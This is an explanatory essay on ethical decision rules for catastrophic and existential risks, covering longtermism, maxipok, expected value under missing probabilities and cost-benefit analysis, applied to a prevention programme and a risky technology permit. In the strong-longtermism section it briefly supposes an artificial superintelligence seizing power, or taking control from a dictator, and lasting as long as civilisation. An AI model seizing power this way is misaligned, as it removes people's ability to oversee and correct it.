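# Ethical frameworks for catastrophic and long-term risks, and the decision rules they give

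## What makes catastrophic risks hard to decide about

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could each kill billions of people or end human history. Governments and companies already make choices that raise or lower these risks, such as how many missiles to keep on alert, which virus experiments to fund, or when to release a new AI system. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed several ethical frameworks for such choices. They include longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, cost-benefit analysis, which compares gains and losses in money, precautionary principles, methods for choosing without firm probabilities, and theories of duty and of what people owe to one another. To be useful in policy, a framework has to yield a decision rule, a procedure that uses what people know about the options to determine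 which are permissible or best.

Such rules are hard to find for catastrophic risks. People disagree about how bad the worst outcomes would be, above all about how much the loss of future generations matters beyond the deaths of people now alive. Nobody has firm probabilities for events that have never happened, either.

### Global and existential catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. No war or plague in history has killed that many. Other writers set the threshold much lower. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, is willing to count the Spanish flu, which killed perhaps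 50 to 100 million people, as a catastrophe.

Some definitions of catastrophic risk don't use a death toll. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney held that if two risks have the same average number of deaths, the more catastrophic one is the one that is less likely to happen but would kill more people. By this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson objects that this comparison needs precise probabilities, so it cannot classify the dangers of AI or of deliberate interference with the climate, which have none. A definition based only on a death toll does not need precise probabilities.

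An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002), which covered both the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and a drastic, permanent limit on what it could become. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives examples that don't involve extinction, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that takes lasting control of the whole world. If humanity recovers, even after many thousands of years, the event was not an existential catastrophe, however many people it killed. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, cited by Shulman and Thornley, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe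 caused by nuclear war at only 1 in 1,000.

Whether this difference should matter much to policy depends on a comparison that Derek Parfit (1984) made in *Reasons and Persons* between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the step from the second outcome to the third is very much worse than the step from the first to the second, though he expected most people to think the opposite. In a world of 8 billion people, the first step kills about 7.9 billion and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit's reason was that extinction might destroy nearly all of civilised history, since civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. He thought that people with quite different values could agree on this. Classical utilitarians would mourn the lost happiness,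 and people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness would mourn the science, the art and the progress towards a just world that later centuries might have brought.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of the comparison to the public, with 80% killed instead of 99%. They asked participants to rank the three outcomes, then asked those who put peace first and extinction last which step was worse. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the step from 80% killed to extinction. The shares rose to 50% and 39% when participants read a short text about the long future that survivors could still have, and to 77% and 67% when the text described that future as a utopia. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long term unless someone raises it. The common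 answer therefore depends on what people are thinking about when they give it, though this doesn't settle which answer is right.

Philosophers also disagree about how bad human extinction would be. Greaves notes that if the value of a history is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, it follows easily that early extinction would be enormously bad. This is much less clear if all that matters is what is good or bad for particular people, or if relieving suffering matters far more than happiness. Some writers hold that human extinction would be an improvement because of what humans do to other species.

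Parfit's comparison is about which outcomes are better, and a theory of the good only ranks outcomes. A theory of what one ought to do covers which acts morality requires, permits or forbids. Parfit illustrated the difference with an earthquake that kills thousands. Nobody has acted wrongly, but the outcome is bad in a way that is relevant to what people should do. A judgment about which outcomes are better doesn't settle which acts are right. Someone may agree that extinction would be far worse than a war with survivors and still deny that a government may impoverish its citizens to make extinction slightly less likely. Someone else may see no loss in the absence of future people and still think it gravely wrong to risk the lives of people alive now.

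### Expected value and missing probabilities

The standard way to bring chances and stakes together is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. If an option A can lead to outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, give a simple case. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, so it beats saving one life for certain, even though it will probably save nobody.

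Expected value can also favour caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, compared with 90 for drug A. The doctor should prescribe drug A, even though one of the other two is certain to be better. A doctor who prescribed drug B and cured the patient would still have chosen badly, so hindsight is a poor way to judge a decision about risk.

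The calculation needs a probability for every outcome, but for many catastrophes some or all of these probabilities are missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* distinguishes three situations. Under risk, in the technical sense, decision-makers know the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under ignorance, they do not know all the outcomes.

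The major threats differ in how well their probabilities are known. Astronomers can calculate with good confidence the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, so Stefánsson treats it as a case of known probability. For climate change, the evidence may support a bound but no single figure; the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of catastrophic social and economic consequences at 10% or more. Stefánsson regards experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction through AI as guesses, and doubts that it is prudent to base decisions on their exact values. With radically new technologies, we face ignorance, because they may have dangers nobody has yet thought of.

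### Estimating the chance of an unprecedented event

Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire by counting past fires. Nobody can do this for a global catastrophe, because there has never been one. The lack of past catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If one had wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to record it, so people will always find that their own species has survived, whatever the true risk was. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes this effect, called the "anthropic shadow", and the main methods that researchers use in place of long-run frequencies. Most of the resulting figures are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes that an event will happen, with reasons that others can challenge.

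The United States and Russia have never fought a nuclear war, but near misses such as false alarms, accidents and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 are one source of evidence about the risk. The engineer Martin Hellman treated a war arising from such a crisis as the last in a chain of four events and multiplied the probabilities of each event given the ones before it. He estimated an annual risk between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis* (2024) describes the same method, with inputs from expert opinion, models and data on similar situations. History can inform the probabilities of the early events in such a chain, but estimates for the final steps, from crisis to all-out war, still rest on judgement.

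Statistical extrapolation estimates the chance of a catastrophe from smaller disasters of the same kind. Researchers have assumed, for example, that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, in which the chance of an event with more than x deaths falls in proportion to x^−α for some fixed α. They fit α to the recorded attacks and use it to estimate the chance of a much larger one. An attack that kills more than 5 billion people would be a thousand times less likely than one that kills more than 5,000 if α is 0.5, and a million times less likely if α is 1. A modest disagreement about α can therefore change the estimate by a factor of a thousand for attacks far larger than any on record.

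Actual estimates have differed by more than that. Beard and colleagues report two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Each was calculated by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of an escape, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

When models can't provide an estimate, researchers ask experts. A recent survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, cited by Coleman and colleagues, found a median estimate of 6% for human extinction this century. The median for members of the American public was 5%. This agreement can mislead, because medians hide the spread of estimates and the answer depends on which experts are asked. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* reports results from a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists put the chance of extinction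 from AI at 3%, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38%.

A very low estimate needs care of another kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or someone may have slipped in the arithmetic. The full probability of a disaster X, given an argument A, is

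P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Suppose a safety study puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such study in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and the true risk in those cases is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the study's own figure. The test case for this argument was the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, but it applies whenever someone offers a tiny probability as reassurance.

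### What a usable rule must supply

Expected value can serve as a standard for which choice is right even when nobody can calculate it, but a policymaker needs a procedure that works with the available evidence. A water board on a low coast, for example, has to know how likely a flood must be, or how good the evidence for one, before it acts. It has to choose between a sea wall, better pumps, moving people inland and doing nothing. If it builds the wall, it also has to know when the wall is high enough, since another metre would always prevent some conceivable flood.

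A decision rule for catastrophes needs a trigger that determines when a danger calls for action. It must also rank the available options, including leaving things as they are, and set a stopping point beyond which more safety is not worth what must be given up for it. A rule can meet some of these requirements without meeting them all. Maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ranks options without probabilities, but on its own it has no trigger to screen out far-fetched dangers.

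### Two test cases

In the *prevention programme*, a country of 330 million people can spend $400 billion over ten years on measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. These figures come from Shulman and Thornley. In the *risky permit*, the same country can allow a new technology that would bring it $1 trillion in benefits. Expert estimates of the chance that the technology causes a global catastrophe range from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The permit's numbers are invented for illustration. In both cases, we assume that a global catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in extinction.

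| | Prevention programme | Risky permit |
|---|---|---|
| Money, for the country | $400 billion cost | $1 trillion gain |
| Money, per inhabitant | about $1,200 cost | about $3,000 gain |
| Chance of a global catastrophe | falls by 1 in 1,000 | rises by between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths worldwide, at 5 billion per catastrophe | 5 million fewer | between 5,000 and 5 million more |
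| Chance of extinction | falls by 1 in 100,000 | rises by between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 100,000 |

The prevention programme comes with a single figure for its effect, so anyone who trusts that figure can apply expected value directly. The permit comes with conflicting risk estimates, and the expected number of deaths depends on how a regulator combines them. The ordinary average of the two extreme estimates gives a risk of about 1 in 2,000, or 2.5 million expected deaths. Averaging their orders of magnitude gives about 1 in 32,000, or some 160,000 expected deaths. Nothing in the evidence favours either method. The lowest estimate is also open to the doubt Ord and colleagues raise, that the reasoning behind an estimate may be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100, and the true risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall risk is about eleven times what the optimistic experts claim.

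At the pessimistic end of the range, the permit adds exactly as much danger as the programme removes. For someone who counts only outcomes and their probabilities, refusing the permit would then do as much good in lives as funding the programme. Many people still see a moral difference, because a government that declines to fund the programme leaves an existing danger in place, whereas one that grants the permit creates a new danger and imposes it on others. Those others are mostly foreigners. The $1 trillion goes to 330 million people, but the risk falls on everyone alive, with more than twenty people abroad exposed for each one at home. Some frameworks give weight to the difference between imposing a risk and leaving one in place, or to the consent of the people exposed. Others consider these only where they change the outcomes.

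## Longtermism and maximising expected value

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is one of the main moral priorities of our time. Its supporters, including Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that an astronomical number of people could live in the future, and that the moral importance of an event does not depend on its date, so suffering in the year 3000 is as bad as the same suffering today. If this is right, a choice that alters the prospects of everyone who might ever live has much higher stakes than one that affects only people alive now. Under expected value maximisation, a policymaker then estimates how much each option changes the expected value of the whole future and picks the option that raises it most.

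### From astronomical stakes to maxipok

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of speeding up technology. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the region would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Faster technology would reduce that loss, but nothing we do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than decades, whereas an existential catastrophe would prevent settlement entirely. Because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

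The argument does not depend on space travel. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) bases its most cautious estimate on a billion people living on Earth at any time for another billion years, which gives 10^16 lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

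Maxipok and maximin are easy to confuse, but they lead to very different choices. No action can remove the risk of extinction entirely, so the worst case is always extinction. Someone who followed maximin would have to plan as if extinction were certain, and might as well enjoy the time left. Maxipok takes the probability of catastrophe into account and favours whatever reduces it.

Bostrom's argument assumes that extra happy lives make the world better. "Person-affecting" views, which count only what is good or bad for particular people, reject that assumption. Bostrom estimated that, on such a view, extinction would matter mainly because each person alive would lose about 40 years of life. He put this loss in the same range as the harm from world poverty and disease. Reducing the risk would therefore be very important, but it would override everything else only if people alive today had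 some chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) applied the argument to particular dangers. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) cites the book for the judgement that technology now poses much more existential risk than nature does. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), Ord's highest priority is AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

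### Strong longtermism and the benefit ratio

The most careful statement of the view comes from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) have since included the paper in their collection *Essays on Longtermism*. Its main thesis is *axiological* strong longtermism, a claim about which options are best. Whether people are obliged to choose them is a further question. The thesis concerns the most important decisions that people face today, such as how a society spends money that it could use for any purpose, and it has two clauses:

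- Every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Every option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Here, the far future begins about 100 years from now, and "good" means expected benefit, judged on the information available at the time and compared with wasting the money. Greaves and MacAskill accept that near-term projects do a great deal of good, but hold that the best far-future projects do many times more.

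Both clauses rest on a simpler claim about the *benefit ratio*, that the largest far-future benefit a society can achieve without net harm to the near future is many times larger than the largest near-future benefit. Suppose the first benefit is worth 100 units and the second is worth 1. The best option overall is then worth at least 100, so any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future. If we also set aside options that do net harm in the near future, the largest possible far-future benefit is 100 units, so 89 is close to the best available.

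One good example would therefore be enough to establish the thesis for a society's spending. One objection is that the effects of most actions seem to fade, so people may not be able to predictably affect the world more than a century ahead. Greaves and MacAskill reply by pointing to *persistent states*, conditions in which the world, once there, will probably stay for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest case, and survival is another, though a less secure one. If the world has not yet settled into one of these states, and an action today changes the odds between them, the effect lasts as long as the state does.

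Their other example is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Such a system might seize power, or a dictator might use one to crush all opposition and then hand control to it. Because software can copy itself and does not age, the regime could last as long as civilisation. Many people or conscious machines might live under it, and someone who thinks nothing is lost if future people never exist can still care how good those lives would be. Greaves and MacAskill use this case to show that strong longtermism does not depend on extinction being bad.

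### What $100 can do

Greaves and MacAskill use three figures for the expected number of future lives. The lowest, 10^14, assumes 10 billion lives per century over a million years on Earth, with no chance of settling space or creating conscious machines. Thornley's *Summary* reaches the same number from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years. The middle figure, 10^18, comes from a one-in-a-billion chance that humans fill the solar system. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, because expected value gives so much weight to the largest possibilities. A 0.01% chance that humans settle the whole Milky Way would alone add 10^32 lives. They recognise that some readers will distrust a conclusion that depends on such scenarios, so they repeat the calculation with the lower figures.

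The benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves about one life per $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Each far-future estimate multiplies the reduction in extinction risk that $100 buys by the number of future lives.

- **Asteroids.** NASA's Spaceguard Survey had spent $71 million by 2012 on tracking large asteroids. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of one at least 10 km across would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. The remaining risk of such an impact in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Finding the last of these asteroids might cost $1.2 billion, which would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion.
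- **Pandemics.** Published estimates of the chance that a pandemic ends humanity this century run from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill take 1 in 22,000 and assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would reduce it by 1%.
- **AI.** They assume a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

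| Lives saved or added per $100 | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Spaceguard Survey, already carried out | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

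If the future holds 10^18 or more lives, every project has a higher expected value than bednets. If it holds 10^14, further asteroid work falls short of bednets by a factor of about 800, and pandemic preparedness falls just short. The Spaceguard Survey beats bednets by a factor of two, but nobody can fund it again. Of the projects that can still be funded, only AI work beats bednets, by a factor of 4,000.

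On the lowest population figure, the case therefore depends on the estimate with the least evidence, the one for AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their inputs date from 2018 to 2021, when the only major foundation focused on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it, and those inputs do not describe today's AI systems or budgets. Their 0.1% risk of AI catastrophe was cautious for its time, since a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers had a median of 5%. It is also lower than both tournament forecasts of extinction from AI mentioned earlier. The assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes is harder to check. If the risk and the share prevented were both 0.001%, AI work would save 0.001 lives per $100 on the lowest population figure, fewer than bednets would. Greaves and MacAskill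 find that combination unreasonable, but accept that the issue is contentious.

A society that distrusts all these projects could still pay for research into which projects work, or put money into a fund that pays out when a good opportunity appears. A critic who rejects strong longtermism on the grounds that we can't influence the far future must therefore hold that no worthwhile opportunity exists now and that none is likely to appear later.

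The argument needs a zero rate of pure time preference, meaning that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. At a rate of 1% a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now would count for about 1/20,000 of a life today. The argument also assumes that humanity will last a long time if it survives this century, which the philosopher David Thorstad has questioned. Greaves and MacAskill regard the weakest points in their case as the cost-effectiveness figures, our possible cluelessness about the long-run effects of what we do, and the charge that it is fanatical to pursue tiny probabilities of vast gains.

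### The two test cases

The $400 billion prevention programme lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. Assuming 10^14 future lives, that saves 1 billion lives in expectation, besides the deaths it prevents among people now alive. The same money spent on bednets would save 100 million lives, so the programme does better by a factor of ten. This comparison favours bednets, because it assumes that charities could keep saving lives at $4,000 each at any level of spending.

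For the permit, the comparison is with the good that $1 trillion could do. At the bednet price, it would save 250 million lives.

| Expected future lives gained or lost | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention programme | 1 billion gained | 10 trillion gained | 10^19 gained |
| Risky permit, at 1 in a million | 1 million lost | 10 billion lost | 10^16 lost |
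| Risky permit, at 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion lost | 10 trillion lost | 10^19 lost |

On the lowest population figure, the permit passes only if the chance of a global catastrophe is below about 1 in 4,000, so it passes at 1 in a million and fails at 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average of the experts' estimates is above that threshold, so using it means refusing the permit, but averaging their orders of magnitude gives a figure low enough for approval. Greaves and MacAskill average orders of magnitude in their pandemic estimate because, they argue, an ordinary average mostly follows the highest number. Few countries would spend the whole $1 trillion on saving lives abroad. If citizens keep the money, it does less good, so the chance of catastrophe has to be lower for the permit to pass. Even at 1 in a million, the expected loss is a million lives, so the permit passes only if each $1 million of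 benefit does at least as much good as saving one life.

With 10^18 or 10^24 future lives, the permit fails at every estimate in the range. At 10^24 lives, $1 trillion could not justify a chance of extinction greater than about 1 in 4 quadrillion, and no safety study could show that a risk is that small. In practice, the permit could be justified only by evidence that the technology reduces other threats to humanity's future by more than it adds.

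The case for the prevention programme depends less on the number of future lives than on the assumption that 1 in 100 global catastrophes ends in extinction. With 10^14 future lives, the programme would save fewer lives in expectation than bednets if the true share were below about 1 in 1,000. If only people alive today are counted, the programme would save 5 million lives and bednets would save 100 million.

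### When to stop spending

Maxipok gives the same answers as the highest population figure without needing a population figure. The prevention programme makes an OK outcome more likely, so the government should fund it. The permit makes an OK outcome less likely, so the government should refuse it unless the technology also lowers other existential risks. Maxipok is useful as a working rule because officials can compare programmes by how much they reduce existential risk, without estimating how many people might live in other galaxies.

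Maxipok has no stopping point. Under the rule, if a second $400 billion would reduce the risk slightly further, the government should spend that too, and so on until its citizens have only what they need to keep working on safety. Bostrom meant the rule as a guide to using scarce altruism well. Unlike a donor with a fixed sum to give, a finance ministry has to decide how much is enough.

Maximising expected value can still limit how much to spend on reducing existential risk, because each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Greaves and Tarsney consider an example in which money is split between reducing existential risk and ordinary consumption. They assume logarithmic returns, so doubling the spending always adds the same amount of good, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. The best split is the one at which an extra dollar does equal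 good in either use. The world starts by spending 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. If an extra dollar at that level does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone in extreme poverty, the best level is about 0.25% of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71%, which would leave each person about $3,600 a year to live on.

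Longtermists disagree about which ratio is nearer the truth, so the rule has a limit, but nobody knows where it is. The prevention programme costs $40 billion a year, which is 0.04% of world income on these figures and well within even the lower limit. Greaves and Tarsney use *minimal longtermism* to mean the modest view that some governments, donors and people choosing careers should put significantly more into reducing a few technological risks. *Expansive longtermism* holds that far-future effects settle nearly every decision, and would still do so if more than half of the world's income went on improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument supports only the minimal version. Greaves and MacAskill likewise say they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

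### Improving the futures in which humanity survives

Some longtermists now reject maxipok even as a guide to priorities. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If a free future is worth 100, doing without the world government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and creating it has a value of 95. Anyone who followed maxipok would create the world government, even though that option has the lower expected value.

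To separate the two effects, MacAskill and Assadi write P for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K for the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one. Compared with a baseline b, an action x changes expected value by

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, here 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second is the change in the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided, here 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Maxipok works only if the first term nearly always determines which option has the higher expected value.

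That would be so if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to one very high value, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call *Dichotomy*. Bostrom has said that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide in roughly this way, and has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or different groups might divide up space and some use their share well and others badly, so that the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes. MacAskill and Assadi also think this century is at least as likely to bring "lock-in", in which values or institutions become practically permanent, as extinction.

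Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi attack an especially strong version of maxipok, which needs an especially strong version of Dichotomy to support it. Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it does not have to be right every time. The world-government example shows that it can fail, but not how often. If most lasting mistakes would destroy nearly all of the future's value, they would count as existential catastrophes, and maxipok would still be a good guide in most cases.

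In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues for working to improve the quality of the future. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but can expect a future only 10% as good as the best feasible one if it does. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views, but they measure only the size of each problem. It is much less clear whether anyone knows how to make the distant future better. He considers this the strongest objection to his proposal, and concludes only that improving the future and reducing the risk are in the same range of importance.

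Instead of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi propose focusing on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the legal rights of conscious machines and the division of resources in space. This threshold can help a government choose which issues to study, but it does not settle individual budgets or permits. Counting only extinction, each of the two test cases changes the value of the future by at most 0.001%, a hundredth of the threshold.

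The prevention programme might also affect the quality of the future. If it included permanent surveillance that made every later century worse by more than 1 part in 100,000, the harm would cancel the programme's whole long-term benefit. Nobody can forecast an effect that small over such a long period.

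## Cost-benefit analysis for people alive today

If only people now alive count, the prevention programme saves far fewer lives than bednets would for the same money. But governments usually judge safety spending by what their own citizens would pay for the protection, not by how many lives the money could save elsewhere, and they routinely spend millions of dollars per life saved on that basis. Several writers argue that, by this standard, governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations.

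The American judge Richard Posner made an early version of the argument in *Catastrophe* (2004), using the value people place on their own lives to show that society should pay a great deal to avoid various extinction risks. Shulman and Thornley use the idea to set a budget for the United States. Under their rule, the government should rank measures against catastrophe by net benefit and fund every one whose benefits, measured in money, exceed its costs.

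### The value of a statistical life

Analysts compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $7 million, although none of them has put a price on their own certain death.

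Researchers have two ways to estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. They can ask people in surveys, or they can observe what people do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra pay they require to service nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wages for risky jobs, and European agencies mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

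These values come from studies of small risks and cannot simply be scaled up to large ones. At $7 million per life, someone would have to pay $70,000 to remove a 1% risk of death and $7 million to escape certain death, which few people could afford. The prevention programme would lower each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, which is larger than the risks in most VSL studies but still small.

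### What the prevention programme is worth

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The figure assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Shulman expects a less severe famine but still puts the expected deaths in the billions.

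The calculation of the programme's benefits has four steps:

1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people. If everyone is equally at risk, each American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9.
2. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves at least 181,500 lives in expectation.
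3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays all the costs at the start and the benefits arrive only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces their value to $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

The programme passes a cost-benefit test because it would cost about $1,200 per American, or $400 billion in total, and provide each with protection worth nearly $2,000. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion, which is more than the programme's cost.

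Several of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than 5 times the costs (about 8 times, on the figures above). Also using the Department of Transportation's main VSL and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio to over 20. The calculation also leaves out the smaller disasters the programme would prevent and all the lives it would save abroad. Some measures that are too expensive for one country would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

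Cost-benefit analysis can give some weight to future generations too, because people alive today may be willing to pay to benefit them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on the refuges.

### The assumed cut in risk

The weakest input is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they do not have the space to defend it fully. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

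The programme breaks even on the cautious figures if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, so it would fail if the true cut were half the assumed 0.1 points. With the higher VSL and the 3% discount rate, a cut of 0.025 points would be enough. The cut also depends on how much risk there is to remove. If the risk is 1.85% per decade, a cut of 0.1 points removes about a twentieth of it. If the risk were ten times smaller, the programme would have to remove a third of it to break even on the cautious figures.

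The result also depends on how analysts value a life. Some analysts of medical spending set a price on each quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. At $100,000 per QALY, the programme's benefits are worth about $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a figure American researchers often cite, they are worth about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has no particular justification and that nobody has updated it for inflation since the 1990s.

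Their argument is much stronger for pandemics, because it doesn't need an estimate for an unprecedented event. One projection put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the risk is about 1% a year. Preventing a fifth of them would cut the risk to 0.8%, which would be worth $32 billion a year. The programme's measures against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, cost about $30 billion a year and make up over 90% of its itemised budget. They would pay for themselves if they prevented that many pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable. The measures against nuclear war and AI disasters cost at most about $20 billion over the decade. On the cautious figures, they need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 32,000.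 There is therefore a good case for the programme even for someone who doubts that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

### The risky permit

The same method compares the permit's $1 trillion gain with the expected number of American deaths. At $7 million per life, $1 trillion is worth about 143,000 lives. A global catastrophe would kill about 183 million Americans, so the permit breaks even if the chance of one is about 1 in 1,280, which is within the range of expert estimates. Anyone who accepts the most pessimistic estimate should therefore refuse the permit, but a slightly more optimistic estimate would justify granting it.

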